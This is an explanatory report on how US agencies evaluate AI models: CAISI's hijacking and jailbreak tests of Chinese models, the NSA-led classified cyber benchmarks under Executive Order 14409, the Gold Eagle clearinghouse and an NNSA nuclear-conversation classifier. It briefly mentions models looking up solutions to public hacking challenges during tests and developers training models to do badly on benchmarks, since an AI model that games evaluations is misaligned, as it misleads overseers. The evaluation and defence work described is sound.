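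His argument is strongest on the framing, because the centre tested for Chinese political bias but not American bias, and Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements do not support such a broad conclusion. They covered seven models from three companies at one point in time, and two of the main findings changed within a year.

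### How later assessments changed the picture

CAISI (2026) reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, DeepSeek's model cost between 53% less and 41% more.

The centre had also found a better way to express the distance between the two countries' models. It borrowed item response theory from school examinations, where a statistician estimates pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

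p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The centre fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, then looks for the American model with the nearest ability and counts the months since its release.

On the centre's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek's V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4's score was closest to GPT-5's, so the centre estimated that V4 was about eight months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose had suggested a gap of about two months.

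The private tests that Hartford distrusted account for part of that difference. V4 scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of graduate science questions, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. The centre committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which rules out the most obvious way to bias the comparison, choosing benchmarks by their results. A single "ability" score still doesn't show whether a model is strong in mathematics but mediocre at hacking.

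The hijacking result later changed for at least one Chinese developer, Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests with 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, which were aimed at four malicious goals and hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. The evaluators ran a separate trial to choose the most effective attack for each model and situation. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

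That zero may overstate resistance to attack, because publicly available attacks are old and, as NIST warned in its March presentation, security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. The centre therefore also used an automated system that keeps altering an attack until it works. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones, though this test covered only one malicious goal and one way of delivering the attack.

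GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even under a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw and stated no malicious purpose. The centre rated its cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026 that is only four months older. Britain's AISI reached the same conclusion for narrow cyber tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

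A few weeks later Kimi K3 did better still, completing a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. The best American models were well ahead, taking full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 attack-building tasks. Kimi K3 did so in none, although its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

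In September 2025 the centre's main warning was that businesses might install a Chinese model that strangers could easily turn against them. By July 2026 the more serious concern was that anyone could download a fairly capable hacking tool and remove any restraints it had. Keeping Chinese models out of American offices was the natural response to the first evaluation, but it does little to address the later concern.

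### The rest of NIST

CAISI is a small part of NIST's work on AI. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory writes the general guidance for organisations that build or use AI. A hospital deciding who should be accountable for a diagnostic tool, or how to record its errors, would consult NIST's AI Risk Management Framework rather than a CAISI evaluation. The AI Action Plan required NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but the revised version had not been published as of March 2026.

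The laboratory is adapting its existing cybersecurity guidance to AI. A "Cyber AI Profile" will apply NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST also keeps a catalogue of security controls, such as rules on who may access a system, and is writing more detailed guidance, called "overlays", that selects and adapts these controls for particular uses of AI. It published a draft outline in January 2026. NIST also runs projects with individual industries, including some that operate critical infrastructure.

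On July 27, 2026, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* the opening of the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models' performance in selected areas on exclusive data. Using data that developers have not seen is a sensible way to deal with leaked test questions. The grades measure performance, however, so a good grade would not mean that a model is safe to release.

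### Staff and money

Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026, and up to $10 million for new work through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests $16 million on top of the centre's existing base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million.

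*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June by NIST's budget director and policy director, gives a slightly higher total of $28 million because it allocates the whole $17 million increase in AI funding to the centre. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), about $0.9 million of that increase is an adjustment to the existing AI budget, and only the remaining $16 million is for expanding CAISSI.

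The budget submission counts CAISI's staff together with NIST's other AI staff. They had 93 positions in fiscal year 2026, and the submission requests 34 more. The new posts include five evaluation scientists and two "senior cyber offense specialists", at annual salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. AI companies recruit people with the same skills and can pay far more. NIST expects to publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in fiscal year 2027 with the extra money, or four without it.

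The administration's budget request would shrink the rest of NIST. It sought $729 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, down from $844 million, and would cut about $4.5 million from the agency's cybersecurity and privacy work. In June the House had marked up a bill with about the same laboratory total, but the House and Senate still had to agree.

### For and against a tester without regulatory power

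The main argument for keeping evaluation in a non-regulatory body is that developers will give it more access. A developer that lends the government a model with its safeguards removed is providing evidence that could be used against it, and would presumably be more guarded if the recipient could fine it or block a sale. Five leading companies have signed agreements and let the centre examine models the public had never seen. This suggests the argument is right but doesn't prove it, because nobody has tried giving the job to a regulator. Companies may also cooperate to stay on good terms with the administration or to get the government's expertise, and they might continue for those reasons even if the centre gained regulatory powers.

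Speed is a better-documented advantage. The centre dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release, and its preliminary findings on Kimi K3 appeared within one week. A regulator whose findings carried legal consequences would have to give the company notice and a chance to reply, and would expect to defend its methods in court. That would take longer, and with new models arriving every few weeks, the developer might replace the model before the findings came out.

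CAISI relies on developers' consent, and companies that expect embarrassing results have the most reason to refuse, so the models it sees may be the safer ones. If it finds something dangerous, it can tell the developer and other agencies, but it cannot require a repair. A confidential warning is enough for a company that wants to fix the problem, but may not be for one under pressure to launch before a rival.

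Other critics question the centre's neutrality, a problem that more power would not solve. CAISI has to evaluate American AI impartially while helping it to dominate world markets, and Lutnick's use of the DeepSeek results shows how easily promotion can influence evaluation. If the centre could also ban products, it would be more tempted to judge foreign ones harshly. Removing its promotional tasks would address the problem and would require no new authority over companies.

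Some members of Congress want to make the centre more permanent. The Obernolte and Trahan (2026) discussion draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a section on it. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would protect the centre from closure by a future administration, but would not by itself oblige any developer to hand over a model.

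## How do the NSA, CISA and the Treasury divide the testing of cyber capabilities?

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA decides how good at hacking an AI model must be to receive special treatment. The Treasury leads the effort to collect and fix software flaws, and CISA defends civilian government networks. The three agencies jointly design the early-access scheme for new models. Their process is classified and runs alongside CAISI's unclassified one, but it depends just as much on developers to hand over unreleased models.

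### A model's path through the scheme

Suppose an American developer is training a closed model, which customers will be able to use only through the company's own service, and its staff notice that the model is unusually good at finding software flaws. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, provides for a voluntary scheme in which the developer can ask the government whether the unfinished model counts as a covered frontier model.

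The government uses classified benchmarks to test the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to develop them. The benchmarks may resemble the tests of Kimi K3, which used attack-building tasks and a simulated corporate network. The NSA could add targets and methods that it knows only from intelligence work.

The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The Treasury helps design the benchmarks but has no stated part in this decision. The three agencies must consult NIST on the scheme's design, but NIST is also not listed among those the director consults on the decision.

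The order is not quite clear about what the director decides. The phrase "such a determination" follows a passage about the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and the order does not say who applies it to each model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interprets the order to mean that the director also rules on individual models. That is the more practical reading, because someone has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else.

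If the model passes the threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may receive the model well before the public does, and the order does not set the length of that gap. The government must accept terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how it uses the model. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to reveal every risk, and that participating companies could face probing questions about a model's design and training data.

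The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. With a few weeks' early access, a power company could find and fix flaws in its control software before attackers had an equally good tool. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, even though early access is also a commercial advantage and excluded companies could reasonably ask why they were left out.

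After that, the developer can release the model regardless of the test results. Section 3 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This clause limits only Section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service pointed to a separate case in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

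### What developers can decline

Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can keep their models out of the early-access scheme but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA bases its decisions on a benchmark that developers "can't see or contest".

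He is right about the text, but in practice the NSA can hardly test an unreleased closed model without the developer's help. A developer that refused would mostly risk having its model labelled after release. The order attaches no penalty to the label, though the label might make the model a more obvious candidate for export controls.

In August the White House told major developers that the testing would not include open-weight models, an exception that does not appear in the order. These models are the hardest to withdraw after release because a company cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. The administration has not publicly explained the exception in detail, but it fits the aim of spreading American open-source models, which any delay before release would hinder. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross,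 then national cyber director, wanted these models to become a leading choice around the world.

### CISA's directives to civilian agencies

Section 2 of the order covers network defence. CISA had until July 2 to issue binding operational directives and other guidance that would speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems and expand services that use AI for defence. It also had to help agencies, states and infrastructure operators (such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities) obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Defense Secretary and the Committee on National Security Systems were responsible for military and classified networks, with the same deadline.

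On June 10, eight days after Trump signed the order, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The directive gave AI as one reason for urgency, because a patch shows attackers the flaw in the old code and AI may shorten the time they need to exploit it.

The directive has agencies rank each flaw by four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
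- Can they automate the attack?
- How much control would a successful attack give them?

*CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies must fix the worst combination within three days and may put off less dangerous flaws. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, because patching does not remove someone already inside. They have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to meet the new time limits. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave its providers the same deadline to adopt matching rules.

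The directive carries out what the order called for on civilian agencies' own systems. CISA had probably started on it before the order, though, since its notice does not mention the order and eight days is little time to write a directive that merges two older ones. The directive does nothing to give rural hospitals access to frontier models, and CISA only recommends the same approach to organisations outside the government.

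### The clearinghouse for software flaws

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws, and the people who maintain software now receive more reports than they can easily check. The order therefore required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse by July 2, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to find and confirm flaws, help decide which to fix first, and keep participants from duplicating one another's scans. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14 and said it was already receiving reports.

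Many of the reports come from outside the government. Software removes duplicates and makes a first check, and reports that meet the requirements become cases in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), run by the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organisation at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute's coordination centre can contact the software's maker and arrange a repair before the flaw becomes public. Officials also planned to search for flaws themselves using closed models such as Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

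Officials have given different accounts of how much of this is new. In July, the White House described VINCE as a new platform. In August, CISA called VINCE its primary tool for coordinated disclosure and described Gold Eagle as an addition to it, Executive Gov reported. CISA's account suggests that Gold Eagle is a useful sorting system added to an existing programme, well short of the "unprecedented" coordination promised at the launch.

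The clearinghouse cannot order anyone to repair software. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that its role is mainly to coordinate, and that the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* traced its legal basis to a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explained that the law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share such information, but that this protection would end on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed the law.

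A month after the clearinghouse launched, specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that it would do all its jobs equally well. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said it could prevent duplicate scanning only among its own participants, since other researchers would still scan whatever they liked. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought the worry about false reports was somewhat out of date because companies had learned to use the new models better. He also saw an important role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Lorenc is not a neutral observer, because Chainguard runs its own coordination project.

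Gold Eagle can probably help most by showing operators which flaws to address first. Attackers can now build an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes, and the security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind attacks by an average of seven days. A small water utility may not know which of a hundred new patches matters, or even that its control system contains the faulty code. The government knows which flaws foreign hackers are likely to want and can warn the utility. It can also suggest another protection if the utility can't patch its equipment.

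The clearinghouse may not have enough staff. Moussouris said that Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports might wait for weeks or months. A backlog would also add to the store of unrepaired flaws, and a large store would attract thieves. Attackers can reach Treasury systems. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports an incident in November at the bureau that tracks financial crime. However, the clearinghouse receives its reports through Carnegie Mellon's platform, so the incident is weak evidence about the security of that store.

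The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) rejects a state-run clearinghouse, arguing that it would invite regulatory capture and let the state see companies' private algorithms and weights. It prefers that researchers report flaws directly under shared norms, and cites Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos directly to other organisations. This system suits companies with their own security teams but offers less to small utilities, which need someone to tell them that a fix exists. A voluntary clearinghouse also does not prevent anyone from reporting flaws directly.

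### Why the Treasury leads

The order does not explain why a finance department should coordinate software repairs. Banks are part of the reason, since some large ones were among the first companies to use Mythos and the Treasury already works with them on security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's personal standing may also have mattered. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), one source described him as "a sober actor" whom companies and infrastructure operators trusted. He was also the contact when Amazon raised concerns about safety at Anthropic, although he did not directly oversee AI testing.

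The Defense Department would have been an awkward choice to lead the clearinghouse, which would have needed help from Anthropic while the company was suing the department. The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on military uses of its models.

CISA was the more obvious choice. Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already given CISA this role, before the administration cut the agency back and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He favoured restaffing the agency and rebuilding those partnerships. Moussouris added that researchers and software makers had come to trust the Carnegie Mellon centre over decades and already worked with CISA, and that the Treasury had no such relationships.

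These objections are strong, but the Treasury's lead matters more for priorities and money than for the daily sorting of reports, which CISA and Carnegie Mellon largely handle. At the launch, Bessent spoke mainly of protecting financial institutions, and a department that knows banks best could easily put banks' software first. The Congressional Research Service also found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget request.

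### What the agencies have delivered

The order assigns the benchmarks and the early-access framework to all three agencies, but the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead for the benchmarks and the Treasury as the lead for the framework. The public has seen more of the defensive work than of the testing.

| Task | Lead | Due | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives to civilian agencies | CISA | July 2 | Directive issued June 10; agencies have until December 7 to meet its time limits |
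| Clearinghouse | Treasury | July 2 | Launched July 14; practical value still unclear in mid-August |
| Classified benchmarks and threshold | NSA | August 1 | No published threshold or results |
| Early-access framework | Treasury | August 1 | Finished on time, according to the White House; still unpublished in September |

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say when companies would start using the framework, which has since become the subject of a lawsuit. In the meantime, the NSA has published warnings, including a September advisory with the FBI and CISA that described how Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). Such advisories are useful to developers, but they do not show that the NSA has tested any unreleased model.

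Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, gave the clearest public account of the agency's plans on August 27, when he told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said that many conversations with developers were under way, but did not name the companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased system. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not establish that the scheme was fully operating.

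"Access" is also ambiguous. The NSA might use a model through the company's service, install a copy on a government network, or borrow one for security testing. Section 3 concerns only the last of these. In the other two cases the NSA would be a customer, which National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 separately encourages.

The order requires the agencies to consult the national cyber director on most of these tasks, but Lawfare questioned whether that office was leading the response to Mythos. Since June, Kirsten Davies has replaced Cairncross as national cyber director in an acting capacity, according to GovCIO Media's *White House CTO Outlines Federal AI Agenda*. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Section 3 does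 not mention Clayton's office.

### Overlap with CAISSI's testing

CAISSI also measures what models can do in a cyberattack, and it was doing so before the order existed.

| | Classified track | CAISSI's unclassified track |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive Order 14409 | Commerce Department statement and agreements with developers |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden behaviour in foreign models |
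| Unreleased models | Closed models that developers choose to submit | Models from developers with agreements |
| Open-weight models | Outside the early-access scheme | Tested, including Chinese ones |
| Results | Classified; shared with developers as appropriate | Shared with developers in confidence; some assessments published |
| Next step | Early access for the government, then for trusted partners | Developer may improve its safeguards |

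The two tracks overlap most on the cyber capabilities of unreleased American models. A developer might give the same model to CAISI under its existing agreement and to the NSA under the order, and answer similar questions twice. The order does not specify whether the NSA can rely on CAISI's results. CAISI's agreements also allow classified testing with experts from other agencies, so classified testing is not limited to the NSA's track.

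Some duplication is useful. If CAISSI rated a model's hacking skills as modest and the NSA found them dangerous, the difference would suggest that the model did much better with methods that are not public, or that one of the tests was faulty. The two agencies would notice the difference only if they compared results, and other agencies no longer have a general duty to send their results to CAISSI.

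CAISI is also the only one of the two that has published evaluations, though the order raised doubts about whether that would continue. On June 26 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and noted that the order had given the lead to other agencies. The centre published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after that letter, so any ban did not cover every model. Both models are Chinese, however, so the assessments do not show whether the centre could still publish on American ones.

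### Should outsiders check the NSA's judgement?

In October, Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order gives the NSA's director too much authority. The director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu argued that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, which makes the results less credible.

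Under the order, the Treasury and CISA help develop the benchmarks, and the director must consult several officials before deciding. But consultation is a weak check, because the director can overrule an objection from CISA, and some of the other officials consulted have no laboratory in which to repeat a test.

Combining the two roles is also normal. The Food and Drug Administration writes standards for medical devices and decides whether a device meets them. But it publishes those standards and explains its decisions to manufacturers, and manufacturers can challenge its decisions in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA can't read the benchmark and has no right of appeal under the order. The secrecy is a bigger problem than the combination of roles, and giving one role to another secret body would not solve it.

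There are good reasons for much of the secrecy. A realistic test may reveal how the NSA breaks into networks or which American defences it considers weak. If the tasks were public, a model could also learn the answers in training, and a developer that wanted to avoid the label could train a model to do badly on them. CAISI has already caught models looking up solutions to public hacking challenges during its tests.

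Another argument for NSA control is that the agency knows how skilled attackers work, so it is better placed than most to judge whether a model would help them or only solve puzzles. It also has staff with security clearances and defends classified networks. A developer is more likely to get an answer within weeks if one official makes the decision. These reasons would still hold if other bodies also examined the evidence.

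Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. In a separate proposal, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

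The assessors could help with technical questions. A tester who gives a model too little time or the wrong tools will underestimate its capabilities, and a second laboratory could discover the error by running the same tasks. Measurement alone cannot determine where the threshold should be, because that depends on how much risk the government will accept before it asks a company to lend it a model.

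The centres are also less independent of the government than of the companies. Several depend on the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, and may hesitate to embarrass an important client. The Software Engineering Institute would have another tie to the government, because it already runs the platform behind the Treasury's clearinghouse. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money but thinks the existing contracts make the cost manageable. Finding the time may be harder, since the government has at most 30 days with a model. The assessors could save some time by checking the benchmarks in advance and repeating only a sample of the tests on each model.

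Published criteria for trusted partners would be easier to introduce. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a rule that partners must operate critical infrastructure, have staff who can repair flaws, and protect the model from theft. A rejected utility could base an appeal on the criteria, and favouritism would be easier to spot.

### The NSA's interest in software flaws

The NSA spies on foreign governments partly by exploiting flaws in the software they use. It also protects American networks, which often run the same software. When it learns of an unknown flaw, it can tell the maker, who will repair it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it. This conflict of interest long predates AI, but a model that finds many flaws makes the agency face this choice more often.

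Defense One reports that current and former officials told the New York Times the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos. They said it was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency therefore both judges how dangerous models are and looks for ones that are good at breaking into computers.

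The same experts may both test models' cyber capabilities and study how to use the models on classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* describes a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's organisation for cyber operations, which studies how to use commercial models safely on highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, but most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center, which Biden made responsible in 2024 for classified cyber testing. The NSA's director also commands Cyber Command. The nominee for both posts told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) in January that he would keep "a strategic balance" between the roles, but outsiders have no way to check this.

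The conflict could give the NSA a reason to set the threshold low, so that more models qualify for early access. The agency could also learn attack methods from a borrowed model and delay reporting the flaws they exploit. Even if the NSA never did this, the fear of it might keep some developers away. But an agency with no experience of attacking networks would be worse at recognising a dangerous model, and the NSA has its own reasons to want flaws in American military systems repaired quickly.

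The order offers some protection because developers can refuse to lend a model or negotiate terms for its use. A strict contract could limit the NSA to testing and require it to report every flaw to the software's maker. But the order calls only for "appropriate" terms, and the framework that might define them is not public. The Treasury's leadership of the clearinghouse is another modest safeguard, because researchers may be more willing to send unrepaired flaws to a department that does not break into computers. However, the order has the Treasury consult the NSA on the clearinghouse, and the Defense Department takes part in it, so researchers would also need to know who can read their reports.

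Kosiba said that people would always check the models' output for compliance with surveillance law and the NSA's internal rules. Both protect people's privacy but do not determine when the agency must disclose a flaw.

Officials from several departments, including Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury, decide whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep the flaw secret for intelligence or military use. They do this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but the NSA serves as the secretariat, and agreements with private partners can restrict what the government discloses. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the process, but it requires nondisclosure terms for borrowed models. Whether the officials in the process learn of a flaw found with a borrowed model may therefore depend on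 how those terms are written.

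## Who evaluates nuclear, chemical and biological dangers from AI models?

The Energy Department tests AI models for nuclear danger, and CAISI leads unclassified testing for chemical and biological danger. No agency has been publicly assigned to lead the classified chemical and biological tests. The classified scheme of June 2026 covers only cyber capabilities.

### Why the work divides differently from cyber testing

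A tester can check a model's attack on a piece of software by running it on a copy of that software. Nobody can safely test a model's advice on a nuclear weapon or a pathogen this way, so an expert usually has to judge it by reading it. The division of work therefore depends on where the experts are and what they are allowed to discuss.

The experts on nuclear weapons work in a few government laboratories, and most of what they know is secret by law. An AI company therefore can't write the answer key for a serious test of what its model knows about nuclear weapons. Government experts can't simply tell the company which of the model's answers are right either, because that would confirm secret information.

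Much of the relevant chemistry and biology is in journals and textbooks, and many people at universities and companies who understand it can write and mark useful tests without a security clearance. Secrecy matters when testers are checking whether a model would help with a method that a particular hostile group is trying, or when the test questions themselves would help an attacker.

The practical obstacles to building nuclear and biological weapons also differ. A nuclear weapon requires material that governments guard closely and that an AI model cannot supply. For biological weapons, a lack of laboratory skill may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of materials, and good advice from a model could make up for some of that missing skill.

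### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Department of Energy tests models through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories. Ten of the seventeen laboratories joined the TRAINS taskforce when it began in November 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

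NNSA's best-documented work on a commercial model is its partnership with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. It began in April 2024, about six months before Biden's memorandum made testing AI models for nuclear risks the Energy Department's job. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) adds that the partners were also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings, so the government was also interested in the results as a potential customer.

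Anthropic's announcement includes no findings from the red-teaming, so outsiders can't tell how much, if at all, the testers found Claude would help a weapon designer.

### The nuclear classifier

The partners then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. It is meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

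NNSA used its red-teaming results to list signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and they used it to build a classifier that runs during conversations.

Testing the classifier was harder, because NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. It ran these through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made corrections, and the two repeated the process.

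In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures also show roughly what the test set contained. If h is the share of weapons prompts, all the errors came from the 5.2% of them that the classifier missed, so

0.052 × h = 0.038

and h is about 0.73. Nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare among real users.

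That difference matters most for false alarms. Only about 80 of the roughly 300 prompts would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. Among 100,000 harmless conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, which could easily outnumber the real cases.

The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic began using it on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. Anthropic has weaker evidence that the classifier catches real threats. It flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running, but those prompts were deliberately alarming,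 and someone trying to avoid detection would presumably ask milder questions.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the project "security theater". She has a background in nuclear safety, and her institute is a research group critical of the AI industry. She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude wasn't trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a good reason not to treat the classifier as proof that Claude was dangerous, but a less convincing argument against having one, because a model could still save a weapons programme time by explaining and combining public material. A worrying series of questions may also be worth detecting even if the model answers them poorly. The red-team findings would help settle the matter, but they aren't public.

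Little has been published about later work. Anthropic offered its approach to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA, but I found little public evidence that any have done so. When Anthropic later described its hopes for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI research programme, it listed the classifier among past projects and wrote mainly about helping scientists work faster. NNSA may well be testing newer models in secret, but the published accuracy figures are still those from August 2025.

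### Who tests for chemical and biological dangers

CAISSI has the clearest public role. Under its earlier name, CAISI, it said its chemistry and biology work involved developing and running evaluations and interpreting what they mean for national security. In March 2026 NIST listed cyber, chemical and biological capabilities among theAI risks the centre evaluates for national security. It did not list nuclear capabilities, which fits the Energy Department's separate role.

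The centre can borrow experts through the TRAINS taskforce, so it doesn't need to employ every kind itself. Homeland Security is a founding member of the taskforce, but its instructions for chemical and biological testing came from Biden's 2024 memorandum and lapsed with it, and its present role is unclear.

The health department's member of the taskforce is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency. Its scientists should be good at judging whether a model's laboratory advice would work, which a security analyst might not be. NIST has not published an account of the tests NIH has taken part in. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which tracks outbreaks, was not a founding member. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, but NIST did not name the newcomers.

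The Energy Department also has a role, since its laboratories do research in biology and chemistry as well as physics. It could therefore plausibly lead classified tests of nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, with NIH and Homeland Security advising.

### How a study measures uplift

A model that answers hard questions about toxic chemicals may add little danger if a search engine gives the same answers. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that such studies increasingly inform decisions about regulating and releasing advanced models.

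In the simplest design, researchers recruit volunteers and divide them at random into two groups. Both groups attempt the same tasks in the same time, usually with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. One group may use the internet, and the other may use the internet and the model. The measured uplift is then

uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

Random assignment matters because volunteers who choose the model for themselves might already be more skilled or more determined.

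Even a careful study can give an imprecise answer if it is small. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but by the usual 95% standard the true figure could be from about −2 to 22. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the range narrows to about 4 to 16. Recruiting 800 people for days of laboratory work would be expensive, so researchers often settle for shorter tasks on a computer.

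Chance is only one source of error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a standard social science framework of four kinds of validity. Statistical validity concerns errors like the one above. Internal validity concerns whether the model caused the difference, which would be in doubt if members of the control group secretly used a chatbot at home. Construct validity concerns whether the task measures the right thing, since a written quiz may measure little of a person's skill at a laboratory bench. External validity concerns whether the result would hold for other people and settings, such as a trained chemist with months to spare instead of a student with an afternoon. The paper adds a fifth principle, which includes transparency and repeatability.

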